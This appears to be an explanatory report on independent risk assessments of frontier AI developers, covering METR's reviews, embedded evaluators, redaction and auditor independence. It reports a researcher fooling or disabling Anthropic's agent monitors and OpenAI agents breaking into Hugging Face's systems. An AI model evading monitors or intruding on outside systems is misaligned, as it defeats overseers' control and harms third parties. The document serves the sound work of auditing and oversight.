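Part of this assessment depended on records that outsiders rarely see. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that information about the models' architecture ruled out long chains of step-by-step reasoning outside the chain of thought, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought has a better chance of noticing a complicated plan. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Graders at Anthropic and OpenAI had seen the reasoning by accident, but the statements could still be true because they covered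 only intentional training.

Any participating company could withdraw without public notice before approving the publication of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew. Each company could also redact or anonymise information about itself. METR noted these changes only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its claims were removed without a note.

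METR gained editorial control in exchange. In the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic could veto publication. For the Frontier Risk Report, the companies received a draft a week in advance but had no right to approve it, and METR made only minor changes in response. This makes the published conclusions more credible, but withdrawing could have served a similar purpose to a veto, because each company saw a private report before METR asked what it could disclose and could still have left if it disliked what it read.

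### Evaluators inside the company

Reviewers who work inside a company can test some of its safeguards themselves. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Some of the weaknesses were previously unknown, so a complete set of Anthropic's documents would probably not have revealed them. METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

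In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

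Charnock and colleagues want such visits to become continuous. They propose that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar work, and that developers give a specific reason for refusing any request. The evaluators would examine the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on them, and the models' alignment. They would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter, and the developer would respond with a plan. If a serious concern remained unresolved, the evaluators could take it to the company's board or another oversight body.

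Continuous access would help evaluators notice changes that make an assessment out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, for instance because the company has added a tool or loosened a filter. An evaluator who visits once can record the assumptions, but someone has to keep checking them.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. The proposal by Charnock and colleagues offers some ways to judge how well a company keeps such a promise. Outsiders can see whether detailed reports appear every quarter and whether the company answers their recommendations, but would have to rely on the evaluators to report which requests the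 company refused.

### Secrets, dependence and unverified answers

Evaluators who work on site are likely to see more trade secrets than those who test a model remotely, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work also allows stronger physical security. They suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated operations, limiting what they can take with them, and putting cooling-off periods in their contracts.

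METR's experience suggests that a review can protect many secrets without misleading the public. METR found that publishing the five redacted passages about Opus 4.6 would have harmed Anthropic somewhat and added little to public understanding of the risk. But it did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the other information it shared in private messages, some of which changed METR's opinion. The DeepMind reviewers recommend that when evidence has to stay private, developers at least state that it exists and explain its role in the argument, and also show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

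Companies may also fear that evaluators will uncover misconduct that damages their reputation or leads to legal trouble. Charnock and colleagues think that clear rules on publication, redaction and legally required disclosures can manage part of this risk. That may persuade a company worried about misunderstandings, but one with something to hide would still have a reason to refuse. Charnock and colleagues also suggest using standard contracts and having a staff member coordinate each visit to shorten assessments.

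Reviewers' dependence on the developer is harder to fix. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have provided access and usage credits. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the Frontier Risk Report. It offered companies the right to leave silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and calls for clearer disclosure standards in future assessments.

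Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They recommend disclosing financial ties, standardising contracts so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and finding other ways to pay for audits. Those measures would do less for METR, which depends on companies for access rather than fees. Requiring outside review by law could help, because a company couldn't avoid scrutiny by ending a voluntary arrangement. Charnock and colleagues cite Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with its rules.

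Reviewers also rely on statements they can't verify. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits at their lower levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate deception, and they want every audit to state its level so that readers know this. Anthropic's "negligible" answer may have been an honest mistake, and one further question was enough to correct it. A company that meant to deceive METR could have repeated the answer. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report, and it again relied on Anthropic's own answer, which was that the company had received no reports of violations related to sabotage risks.

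Embedded evaluators could check some of these things themselves instead of asking staff. With access to the training systems, they could read a random sample of what the reward code received, as Redwood Research suggested Anthropic should have done. A sample of 100 episodes would almost certainly have exposed the error that affected 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, whatever the staff believed about their training.
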